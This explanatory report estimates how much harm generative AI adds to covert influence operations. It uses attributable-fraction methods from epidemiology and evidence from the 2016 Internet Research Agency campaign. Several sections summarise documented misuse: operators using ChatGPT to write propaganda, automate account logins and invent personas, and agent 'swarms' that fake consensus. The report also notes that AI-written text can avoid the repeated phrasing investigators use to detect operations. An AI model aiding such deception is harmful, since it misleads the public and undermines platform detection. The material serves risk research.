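# Estimating how much harm AI adds to influence operations

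## Influence operations and what AI can change in them

An influence operation is a coordinated covert or deceptive effort to change what a target audience believes or does. Governments and politicians run these operations, sometimes through marketing firms. They mostly use fake social media accounts, websites that pose as news outlets, and private messaging groups. Many operators now also use generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. It is harder to establish how much harm AI adds than how often operators use it, because an operation that uses AI might have run without it and done just as well.

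Under this definition, the message can be true and the sender can be domestic. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar definition and gives examples of both foreign and domestic campaigns. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, organised a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. In 2020 Facebook suspended fake personas linked to Brazilian lawmakers and to President Jair Bolsonaro and his sons.

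Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory. A 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans still believed it, but a survey of that kind cannot measure how many believed it because of the Soviet campaign. Misinformation is false content whatever the intent, so it includes disinformation, though the European Commission's *Online disinformation* page limits the term to false content that people share without meaning harm. In May 2023 a Twitter account with a blue check mark posted an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, a case that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023). The hoaxer was spreading disinformation,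 while anyone who shared the picture believing it was real was spreading misinformation under either definition.

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, recording or video of a person or event, made with AI. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act also requires that the content would falsely appear authentic to a viewer. A rather poor deepfake that circulated in 2022 showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, by cutting, slowing, relabelling or staging. Paris and Donovan coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019). A standard example is a 2019 clip of Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, which someone had slowed down so that she seemed drunk. One copy on Facebook had more than 2.5 million views when Good Morning America reported on it.

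### From content to harm

To do harm by persuasion, an operation has to get through four steps. Its operators produce content, real people see it, some of those people change a belief or an intention, and some of these then act differently, by voting another way, staying at home or joining a protest. An operation loses people at every step, and even a million posts persuade no one if no one reads them. All four steps were visible in Houston, where the Russian company used Facebook accounts that posed as American activists, and local people saw the events, believed they were genuine, and came. Goldstein and colleagues consider this effect relatively easy to trace because the protests would not have happened without the company's work, but such cases are rare.

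Some influence operations can work even if nobody believes their content. An operator can bury an unwelcome story just by filling people's feeds with something else. Other operations do damage when people find out about them, because one exposed fake can make readers suspicious of genuine sources.

Generative AI most directly affects the production of content. Language models draft and translate posts, comments and articles. Image models make profile pictures, logos and staged photographs, and voice-cloning tools can copy a person's speech from a recording of about a minute. One interviewee in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), an interview study of online abuse specialists, described using a single prompt to request disinformation in ten languages, which a translator would once have worked through one at a time.

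A model can write posts but cannot supply readers, so getting content seen is a separate problem. A model can still help operators run the accounts that do the posting. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes users who invented US-based and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States, and who also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Investigators have often found fake networks by their "copypasta", the same text on many accounts, but a model can phrase one message differently every time.

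An operator trying to change beliefs can use AI to tailor messages to a reader's age, location or politics. Unlike a leaflet or a mass post, a chatbot can also answer a person's objections for as long as that person keeps replying, and can do so with thousands of people at once. AI has fewer direct uses for changing behaviour. The clearest is a cloned voice that asks someone to act immediately. So far the well-documented cases come from fraud. Kapoor and Narayanan mention an employee who sent 220,000 euros abroad because he thought his boss had authorised it.

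### Warnings and forecasts, 2019 to 2023

Alarm about machine-written propaganda began well before ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation and automated abuse among the possible misuses, and warned that such technologies were making disinformation campaigns cheaper. The company released larger versions in stages, and the full model nine months after the announcement. By then, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. Either few people with a motive to misuse the model did so, or their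 misuse went unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

The warnings grew stronger after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A writer in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, thought it almost certain that a "tidal wave of misinformation" would overrun society. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Political Disinformation and AI* (2023), considered language models uniquely suited to internet propaganda but said that nobody yet knew what effects they would have.

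Goldstein and colleagues published the most systematic forecast of the period in January 2023. They came from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts. They sorted the likely changes into actors, behaviour and content, categories familiar to disinformation researchers.

Under actors, they expected cheaper text to attract a larger and more varied group of propagandists, and to favour firms that sell propaganda services. Under behaviour, they expected existing campaigns to grow, expensive tactics such as testing messages across platforms to become affordable, and new tactics to appear, especially personal conversations with a chatbot. Under content, they expected better messages from operators who lack the language or culture of their target, and fewer of the repeated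 phrases and odd idioms that investigators use to catch them.

Suppose one person reads a model's drafts and posts the usable ones, and running the model costs almost nothing. If one draft in five is usable, AI saves money as long as that person can read more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. Goldstein and colleagues thought that 2022 models could already meet this standard for some unsophisticated campaigns.

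The researchers had high confidence that language models would be useful to propagandists. In a shorter summary, *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, they judged that the models would likely transform online influence operations, but they were less sure how. They presented their projections as plausible futures, not explicit forecasts, and named several things that could change the outcome, such as when easy-to-use tools would reach the public and whether governments would agree to hold back. They also allowed that improvements in the models might bring diminishing returns, since a model that writes long, subtle articles adds little if most operations work by flooding people with short posts.

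Easy-to-use tools arrived almost immediately after the forecast, and no norm of restraint took hold. In its fourth annual report on foreign manipulation, the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, describes AI as fully embedded in Russian and Chinese operations (EEAS 2026). The forecast was therefore right about adoption, but adoption alone does not show whether AI changes what audiences believe or do.

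In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to a language model called LLaMA, and within days someone had posted it on a file-sharing network. This made LLaMA an open-weight model in practice, which anyone could download and run without Meta's oversight. That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), warning of spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They did not list disinformation, though others had raised it as soon as the model leaked.

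Kapoor and Narayanan had already answered that worry in March, in their post *The LLaMA is out of the bag*. Models only slightly weaker had been public for years, they wrote, and they knew of no documented malicious use outside one research study. They proposed that people should rethink the risk if no reports appeared over the next few months. Reports soon did appear, and by the time of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI had been publishing case studies of such misuse for two years. The claim that operators would have little use for the models turned out to be wrong, but Kapoor and Narayanan's other argument, that writing was never the hard part, does not depend on it.

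### Two positions

Some argue that AI matters a great deal because cost has kept many would-be propagandists out and limited what the rest could attempt. On this view, lower costs bring in more actors and allow longer campaigns in more languages. The EEAS takes this position, as does *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of AI models that uses real material from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed operations. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of India and Taiwan, supports a modest version, in which propagandists gain far more in efficiency than in ability to deceive.

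Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, make the strongest claim about what AI could change. They describe swarms of AI agents that coordinate, enter online communities, imitate the people there and adapt to their reactions, until members see a consensus that does not exist. On this account, AI does more than make posts cheaper, because people take cues from what others around them seem to think. This is still a warning about the near future. As recently as October 2026, Schroeder and Badji, in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, though the components were becoming better and easier to get.

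Kapoor and Narayanan hold the opposing view. They argue that the bottleneck is distribution, or getting a message into people's feeds, and that generative AI does not make this easier. The Pentagon picture briefly moved the stock market, but an old photograph of a bombing could have served as well. The hoax spread because its author had a badge that made the account look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers repeated it. A related argument is that if only a limited number of people want a certain kind of falsehood, and they already have plenty, more of it changes little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised by Inside Privacy, gives this side some support. It finds that AI content shifts beliefs in experiments, but that evidence of manipulation at scale remains thin. The evidence may also be thin because researchers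 can seldom see who read a post and what they did afterwards.

Much of the disagreement is about whether production and distribution are separate. They are separate for a fake news site that nobody visits, where a thousand extra articles will not help. But a persona that chats with members of a forum for months and collects followers distributes its message by writing, so easier writing increases its reach. Kapoor and Narayanan partly grant this, since in the LLaMA post they named personalised conversation, rather than cheaper messages, as probably the biggest threat from language models. The same facts can also fit both views. China Observers, in a commentary on the EEAS report, notes that the AI-made videos and cartoons of Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network, attract little engagement, but that their volume gives an impression of widespread sentiment.

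### What a count of AI use leaves open

The EEAS detected 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025 and found that AI tools were used in one in four. It warns that its sample is selective and not representative, and one campaign may account for several incidents. Even a perfect count would not measure harm. Suppose investigators know of 100 operations, 30 of which used AI. Together, the 100 operations changed the minds of 10,000 people, 3,000 of them through the 30 that used AI.

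If those 30 operators would have hired writers, reused old photographs and changed 2,950 minds without AI, then AI added 50, or 0.5% of the total. If 25 of the 30 would never have started without AI, and the other five would have changed only 300 minds between them, then AI added 2,700, or 27%. In both cases 30% of known operations used AI, but the attributable fraction, which is the share of all the harm that would not have occurred without AI, is different. This fraction can also exceed 30% if the operations that depend on AI have the largest effects.

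An influence operation may count as one that used AI even if AI added little to it. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of Russian users who were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that they used ChatGPT mainly to write promotional posts, and also to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels. The website was the core of the operation, and 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled there were copied from elsewhere. Typical posts drew few views, and a person with decent English could have written them in an afternoon.

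The count includes only known operations, which adds further uncertainty. If AI removes the copied phrases and clumsy grammar that give operations away, those that use it will be missing from the count more often than the rest, and the true share will be above 30%. But using AI can also expose an operation. OpenAI found the Burke Institute operation, which had not been reported before, by starting from its AI-generated posts. Where that happens often, the count overstates how common AI is, and in some operations AI may even have reduced the harm.

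## Defining the harm attributable to AI

Marginal harm is the harm that influence operations do with AI minus the harm they would have done in a stated counterfactual without it. Dividing marginal harm by total harm gives the attributable fraction, a measure from epidemiology. According to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, Morton Levin introduced it in a 1953 paper on lung cancer. Researchers have since used it to estimate how much removing a given cause would reduce gout, depression and many other illnesses.

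### Relative risk and the attributable fraction

Epidemiologists call people who have smoked "exposed" to smoking. The relative risk (RR) is the smokers' risk of disease divided by the risk they would have had if they had not smoked. For influence operations, the exposed unit is an operation whose operators used generative AI, regardless of who saw the posts. Because operations vary in how much harm they do, RR here is the average harm done by operations that used AI, divided by the average harm the same operations would have done without it.

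The attributable fraction among the exposed is:

(RR − 1) / RR

If RR is 1.2, this comes to 0.2 / 1.2, or 16.7%. A sixth of the harm from operations that use AI would not have occurred without it. To find AI's share of all the harm, including harm from operations that never touched AI, one also needs p, the proportion of operations that use it. Levin's formula for the whole population is:

p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

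If an operation without AI does one unit of harm, AI adds an average of p(RR − 1) units per operation across all operations. The denominator is the average total harm per operation.

Suppose there are 100 operations and 40 use AI. Each of the 40 does 1.2 units of harm but would have done 1.0 without AI. Each of the other 60 does 1.0.

| | Operations | Harm with AI as it is | Harm without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
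| Use AI | 40 | 48 | 40 |
| Do not use AI | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All | 100 | 108 | 100 |

Operations that use AI account for 48 of the 108 units of harm, or 44%. But 40 of those 48 units would have occurred without AI. AI added 8 units, so the attributable fraction is 8/108, or 7.4%. Levin's formula gives the same answer.

Counting trivial uses of AI does not change this result. If another 20 operations had used a chatbot only to design a logo, with no effect on the harm they caused, operations using AI would make up 60% of the total and account for 63% of the harm, but AI would still have added 8 units. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) explains that a broader definition of exposure raises the attributable fraction when the newly included cases have a higher risk than those left unexposed.

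New entrants change the result. If 10 of the 40 operations would not have existed without AI, the harm without AI falls to 90 units, so AI added 18 units, or 16.7% of the total. This equals the earlier fraction among the exposed only by coincidence. Levin's formula now gives the wrong answer. Without AI, the 40 operations would have done only 30 units of harm, so RR is 48/30, or 1.6, and the formula gives 19.4%. The formula assumes that, without AI, the exposed operations would have done as much harm on average as the rest, but they would have averaged only 0.75 units because ten of them would have done nothing.

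The same problem arises in medicine. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented population in which people with high blood pressure also exercise less, so they would be at higher risk of disease anyway. High blood pressure causes 20% of the disease, but Levin's formula gives 18.4%. Ferguson and colleagues recommend the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen's formula, which multiplies the exposed group's share of the cases by (RR − 1)/RR. For the 100 operations, 0.444 × 0.375 gives the correct 16.7%.

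Both formulas give wrong answers if RR is wrong, as it can be when operators who adopt AI differ from those who do not. If well-funded state agencies are the first to use AI, their operations might have done 1.1 units of harm each without it. With no new entrants, AI would then have added only 4 units, or 3.7% of the total. An investigator who simply compared the 40 operations with the other 60 would find 1.2 units per operation against 1.0 and attribute 7.4% of the total to AI.

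### Three counterfactuals

There are at least three ways to imagine influence operations without AI, and each gives a different estimate of the harm AI adds. Levine argues that an attributable fraction measures preventable harm only if someone can name an intervention that would remove the exposure. For example, persuading people to eat better and performing liposuction on all of them might both reduce obesity, but they would not prevent the same number of deaths.

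One comparison removes AI from **a single operation** and leaves everything else unchanged, including other operators' tools. If the operation is one of the 30 that would have run anyway, its harm falls from 1.2 units to 1.0, so AI added a sixth of the harm. If it is one of the ten that depended on AI, AI added all of the harm. This comparison helps an investigator or platform decide how to respond to a particular kind of operation. If AI added only a sixth of the harm, software that blocked every AI-written post would leave most of the harm in place, and closing the accounts would do more good.

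**A world without generative AI.** In this comparison nobody has generative AI, including the platforms that use it to find fake accounts and the readers who use it to check claims. Adding up the harm AI contributes to each of the 40 separate operations gives 18 units, but the total may differ when nobody has AI. Suppose that without AI, platforms would catch fewer operations, and each of the 90 that remained would do 1.05 units of harm instead of 1.0. The harm without AI would be 94.5 units, so AI added 13.5, or 12.5% of the total harm with AI. This figure suits a government deciding how much to spend on protecting the public from AI-assisted propaganda as a whole. It is little help in deciding whether to release one more model, since nobody can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

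One comparison withholds a single developer's model and leaves all others available. Suppose 20 of the 40 operations use one company's model. If the company had never released it, 18 would have switched to a rival's model with no loss, and the other two would have run without AI. The model then added 0.4 units of harm, or about 0.4% of the total. This figure depends almost entirely on how many operators would switch, and it would be much higher for a model with no close rival. A developer needs this comparison when it decides whether to release a model or how strictly to police its use.

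AI companies already reason this way about other dangers. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge this well, since they often lack information about a rival's model and safeguards. Some harms grow with the number of users, even when the models are equally capable.

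*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring the risk a model adds. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI, for instance by including only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Developers are inconsistent about which they use, and with a post-AI baseline each model can look safe while the total risk keeps growing. For influence operations, even a 2023 baseline includes some modern AI, because ChatGPT had been public since November 2022.

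### Excess cases and contributing causes

*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) showed that people use "attributable" in two senses. An excess case is one that would not have occurred by the end of the study period without the exposure. An etiologic case is one in which the exposure played a causal part, even if the person would have fallen ill later anyway. Every excess case is also an etiologic case, but not vice versa.

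In one hypothetical example, 24 veterans who had been near a nuclear weapons test developed leukaemia over the next 20 years, when only 18 would have done so without the radiation. The radiation might have caused six cases and played no part in the other 18. Or it might have brought every case forward by five years, harming all 24 veterans, even though 18 would have developed leukaemia within the 20 years anyway. The excess fraction is 25% under both explanations, but radiation contributed to 25% of cases under the first and 100% under the second. A larger study would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict 24 cases with the radiation and 18 without it.

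AI can play a part in an operation without adding to its harm. Suppose a marketing firm uses a language model to write posts that mislead 1,000 people, and would otherwise have paid freelancers to write posts that misled the same 1,000. The model wrote the posts, so it contributed to all 1,000 cases, but its marginal harm is zero. Greenland and Robins give the example of a machine-gun bullet that kills a soldier ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet still caused his death, even though the shell would have killed him ten seconds later.

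Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, call a cause redundant when the outcome would have happened without it, and show that redundancy becomes more common as alternative causes become more common. AI is often redundant for an operator with staff writers, a stock of old photographs and a contract with a troll farm, who has many other ways to reach the same result. It is less likely to be redundant for someone working alone in a foreign language.

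The shares of harm attributable to different causes also do not have to add up to 100%. If a false story needed both a model's translation and a network of bots to spread, removing either would have stopped it, so all of the harm is attributable to each. Greenland and Robins make the same point about asbestos and smoking, whose attributable fractions for lung cancer add up to more than 100% among people exposed to both.

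Which sense to use depends on the purpose. Greenland and Robins recommend the excess fraction for most planning and policy, where the aim is to know how many cases an exposure adds. Both the 7.4% and the 16.7% in the example are excess fractions. The excess fraction can mislead on questions of blame. Greenland and Robins discuss a proposed law that would have compensated people only if radiation was more than 50% likely to have induced their disease. If a court took the excess fraction of 25% as that probability, it would deny compensation to all 24 veterans, even if radiation had harmed every one of them. Similarly, someone judging whether a developer shares responsibility for an operation may care that the developer's model wrote the posts, whether or not freelancers could have written them. Columbia Public Health describes the excess fraction as a lower bound on the causal share, so a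 small attributable fraction does not prove that AI played a small part.

### Outcome, period and population

A "unit of harm" must refer to a specific outcome, because AI might add a great deal to one kind of harm and nothing to another. An operation might aim to change votes, keep voters at home, frighten a journalist or make readers distrust everything they see. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that the most common fear in the literature was the erosion of democracy, which is too broad to measure as a single outcome. They suggest a narrower measure, which is whether false information about polling places stops people from voting. Researchers could ask people who had planned to vote what they had read and whether it led them to the right place.

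The choice of outcome also affects what we can learn from a published figure. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) covers 112 false or misleading items made or altered with AI, which people across the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. It found that 46 of them (41%) had a substantive potential to cause particular kinds of harm, such as financial loss or damage to health, or had already caused or contributed to such harm. This outcome includes harm that has not happened and harm that also had other causes. The 41% covers only items made or altered with AI, so calculating RR would require the same figure for comparable items made without AI.

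The period over which harm is counted matters because many harms would eventually have happened without AI. Greenland and Robins point out that before modern life support, rabies killed practically everyone who developed it, yet for people born in 1860 the excess deaths from rabies over 120 years are zero, since all would have died by then anyway. Influence operations often have deadlines. If AI lets an operator spread a rumour three days before an election instead of three days after, every vote the rumour changes is marginal harm, although just as many people might have believed it a year later without AI. A short period can also miss harm, for instance from a fake persona that spends a year gathering followers before it pushes a political claim.

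Attributable fractions also differ between populations. The gene for phenylketonuria causes severe intellectual disability only in people who eat enough of one amino acid, so the fraction attributable to the gene is close to zero in a population that eats little of it. Greenland and Robins conclude that such fractions describe particular populations under particular conditions and are not biological constants. AI presumably adds more harm where operators lack fluent writers. If so, a fraction estimated from English-language operations aimed at Americans may not apply to operations in Taiwan or Moldova.

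An estimate of the fraction of harm attributable to AI should also give the absolute amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) uses the example of heart attacks and shark attacks. Heart attacks kill far more people, so a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be much worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Similarly, if AI accounted for all the harm from a tiny Telegram channel and 2% of the harm from a network that reaches millions, it could still be adding much more harm through the network.

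### When AI reduces harm

Marginal harm is negative if operators would have done more damage without AI. Their AI-written posts might be duller than their old ones, or might help investigators find them, as happened when OpenAI traced the Burke Institute operation from its AI-generated posts. If each of the 40 operations did 0.9 units of harm with AI and would have done 1.0 without it, the total across all operations would be 96 units instead of 100. Levin's formula then gives −4.2%, which makes no sense as a share of the harm that occurred. Epidemiologists use a prevented fraction in such cases, dividing the harm avoided by the harm there would otherwise have been, which here gives 4%.

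Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If AI doubles the harm from ten operations and causes ten others of the same size to be shut down before they reach anyone, the average effect is zero, though AI made a large difference to all 20.

Marginal harm for the world as a whole could be negative even if AI helped every operator who used it, because defenders use it too. In the example with ten new entrants, marginal harm would be negative if each of the other 90 operations would have done more than 1.2 units of harm without AI-assisted detection.

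### Assessing marginal risk in practice

The formulas show how to combine the numbers but not how to get them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a procedure for one decision, whether to release a model's weights. They define marginal risk as the additional risk to society from open models compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or another reference point. "Marginal" here means additional, and an additional risk can be large. Their framework has six steps, which could apply to influence operations as follows:

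1. Identify the threat, including who the operators are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. A state agency and a lone activist need separate analyses.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models, such as what troll farms already do.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as platforms' removal of fake accounts.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond this.
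5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, including with AI of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps can lead to opposite conclusions about different dangers. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Attackers had long had tools for finding software flaws, and defenders could use the same models. Photoshop had made fake sexual images possible for years, but a model adapted to one person's face lets people without skill make them, and these models can run on a phone.

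Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Their example for disinformation, a 2023 analysis by Musser, addressed the threat and the existing risk but not existing defences or evidence of marginal risk. They stress that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but cannot by itself show that open models increase the risk. They also acknowledge that the framework does not weigh risks against the benefits of release and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Its main requirement, evidence of marginal risk, is still rarely met. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

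Lai and colleagues started with the problem of measurement. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, held a workshop with 16 participants, some who investigate AI abuse and others who specialise in measuring change. Beforehand, the organisers reviewed 86 articles and reports on how generative AI might harm the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine were one-off studies of narrow topics, such as whether people could tell AI-made content from human work. The participants arrived at four questions that any serious study would have to answer.

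One question is which methods can reliably show that AI produced a piece of content. Without them, researchers cannot estimate p, and operations that use AI undetected end up in the comparison group. In six of the seven scenarios the workshop discussed, researchers could not measure AI's effect without such detection. The exception was medicine, where a hospital can record when its doctors use AI.

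Measuring change also requires a baseline. Police and banks were already recording losses from online scams before generative AI, so researchers can look for a rise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly recommends reviewing a model of cyberattack risk if it predicts ten times the usual damage but the yearly figures do not change. Influence operations have no such yearly figures. Lai and colleagues found that most of what is known about them comes from separate case studies and investigations, which nobody has compiled systematically.

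Workshop participants also asked whether the system under study is controlled or sprawling. A court keeps records of its cases, so researchers could compare outcomes before and after AI-made evidence began to appear. In an election, voters get their information from many sources at once, and no one has a record of what each voter saw.

An estimate of the harm attributable to AI must also account for whatever else affects the outcome. Lai and colleagues discuss people who stay at home when a hurricane is coming. Researchers can count them, but past studies show that some never received the evacuation order, some did not understand it and some could not afford to leave. A study of whether a fake AI-generated message kept people at home would have to separate the message's effect from these other causes.

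## What influence operations achieve without AI

Once operators have used AI, nobody can observe the harm they would have done without it. Investigators have to infer this baseline from what the same operator did earlier, what similar operators do now without AI, or what the best available method without AI would achieve. Studies from before generative AI give some idea of the baseline. It is probably small for changing votes in American general elections, but researchers know much less about other countries and other kinds of harm.

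### Choosing a baseline

Suppose an operation misled 1,000 people a month in 2022, then adopted AI and now misleads 1,500. A similar operation that still doesn't use AI misleads 1,200, and a well-run team of paid writers could mislead 1,400. Depending on which baseline is used, AI appears to have added 500, 300 or 100 misled people a month, and the attributable fraction is 33%, 20% or 7%.

Comparing an operator with its own past keeps its aims and target audience roughly constant, but other things change over time. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, counted the posts from foreign influence campaigns that appeared in the feeds of 1,496 American Twitter users in 2016. The daily total rose from about 2,000 early in the election campaign to about 10,000 at its height, and reached 24,000 on election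 day. None of the operators had a modern chatbot, but if they had adopted one that summer, a before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole rise to it.

An operation running now without AI faces the same election and platform rules as one that uses it. But early adopters of AI may be better funded, and some operations counted as not using AI may be using it undetected. AI can also affect operators who never use it. If platforms respond to AI-written spam by checking every new account more strictly, operations without AI will do worse than they would have if AI didn't exist, and AI will seem to add more than it does.

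The remaining option is to ask what the operator could have achieved with other tools. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ones. Operators have hired large teams to run fake accounts, posted the same message from many accounts, or used "spintax", which makes small changes to a message according to fixed rules. Teams are expensive, and readers who see several copied or lightly altered messages can easily spot the pattern.

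This baseline is too high if the operator would not have used the best method, or would have used it badly. In a talk summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro described Russian operatives as not very competent and said they judged their work by measures that overstated its impact. The baseline is too low if the analyst overlooks a simple alternative, such as an old photograph with a false caption.

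### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

The best-studied operation from before generative AI is the Russian campaign around the 2016 US election. According to Williams and colleagues, the Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people and at its height published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) puts its output for 2016 alone at over 57,000 tweets, about 2,400 Facebook posts and about 2,600 Instagram posts. That averages nearly 1,200 a week, more than the peak Williams and colleagues give, so the two counts probably cover different things.

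The most quoted figure is Facebook's estimate that the agency's content reached 126 million people. It counts everyone who could have seen the content over two years, so it is an upper limit on reach. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that the same content made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook news feeds, or one item in 25,000. For Twitter, Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million American adults could have seen at least one of the agency's posts in the eight months before the election. They based this on the 63% of their survey sample who had such a post in their feeds and the roughly 51 million American adults who used Twitter.

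Bail and colleagues tested whether contact with agency accounts changed people's opinions in late 2017. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October and again in November. Twitter gave the researchers the identities of 4,256 agency accounts, so they could see which respondents had liked, retweeted or followed one, or had a friend who mentioned one. They compared 44 respondents whose first such contact came between the surveys with 1,106 who had none.

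The researchers measured six outcomes and found no substantial effect on any of them. Two covered feelings towards the other party, such as whether respondents would be unhappy if a relative married one of its supporters. Two covered political views, and two the political accounts that respondents followed on Twitter.

With only 44 people in one group, this is weak evidence that the effect was zero. By a rough calculation that ignores the study's statistical adjustments, a comparison this small could reliably detect only effects above about 0.4 standard deviations, far larger than political advertising usually produces. A wider analysis, covering February 2016 to April 2018, compared 213 people who had interacted with the agency's accounts with 1,017 who had not. It also detected no effect, but it could test only where people placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative.

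Bail and colleagues also found reasons to expect a small effect. Among people who interacted with the agency's accounts, those interactions made up on average 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets. The people most likely to interact already followed mainly politicians and commentators from their own side.

Eady and colleagues could examine the election itself. YouGov surveyed their 1,496 respondents in three waves between April and October 2016 and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts that the respondents followed and identified those that came from the agency.

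Most respondents saw very few of the agency's posts. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four a day, compared with 35 posts from politicians and 106 from national news media. That average overstates what most respondents saw, because 1% of them accounted for 70% of the exposures and 10% accounted for 98%. If that pattern held throughout the last month, the top 1% had about 280 of the agency's posts in their feeds every day, while the bottom 90% had one about every eleven days. Strong Republicans, few of whom needed persuading to support Donald Trump, had roughly nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

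The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in respondents' positions on eight issues, their general ideology, or how far apart they thought the candidates were. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could exclude effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

For the vote, they estimated that the agency's posts reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The top of that interval is about the same size as Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, but it applies only to Twitter users, about 21% of adults. If Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else, and each switch from Clinton to Trump moved the margin by two votes, an effect of that size would have shifted the overall margin by about 0.3 points.

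This is the strongest direct evidence on the agency's effect, but the researchers knew only which posts were in a respondent's feed, not which ones the respondent read. People also chose whom to follow, so exposure was not random. The top 1% was only about 15 respondents, so any effect confined to such people would be hard to find. The study did not cover Facebook, the images and videos that the agency shared, or the hacking of Democratic emails. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper that found significant changes in how often, and in what tone, people tweeted after the agency's bots contacted them. The working paper described those findings as correlational. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

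### What open campaigns achieve

Researchers cannot ethically send real propaganda to randomly chosen voters, but they have run many experiments with ordinary campaigns. These campaigns have more money and local knowledge than most foreign operators, and they do not have to hide.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones to test whether letters, phone calls, home visits and advertising change whom people vote for. In the existing experiments, contact within two months of a general election persuaded an estimated one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate was one in 175. The nine new experiments, which tested face-to-face conversations on the doorstep, had an average effect of zero.

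The experiments did find persuasion in some circumstances. Contact long before a general election often changed people's answers in a survey taken straight afterwards, but the effect faded before they voted. Campaigns also had an effect in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label. The effect on ballot measures averaged about three percentage points. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the end of a general election most voters have heard what they care to know and fall back on their party. An operation that spreads a claim about a little-known issue may therefore face less resistance than one that promotes a presidential candidate.

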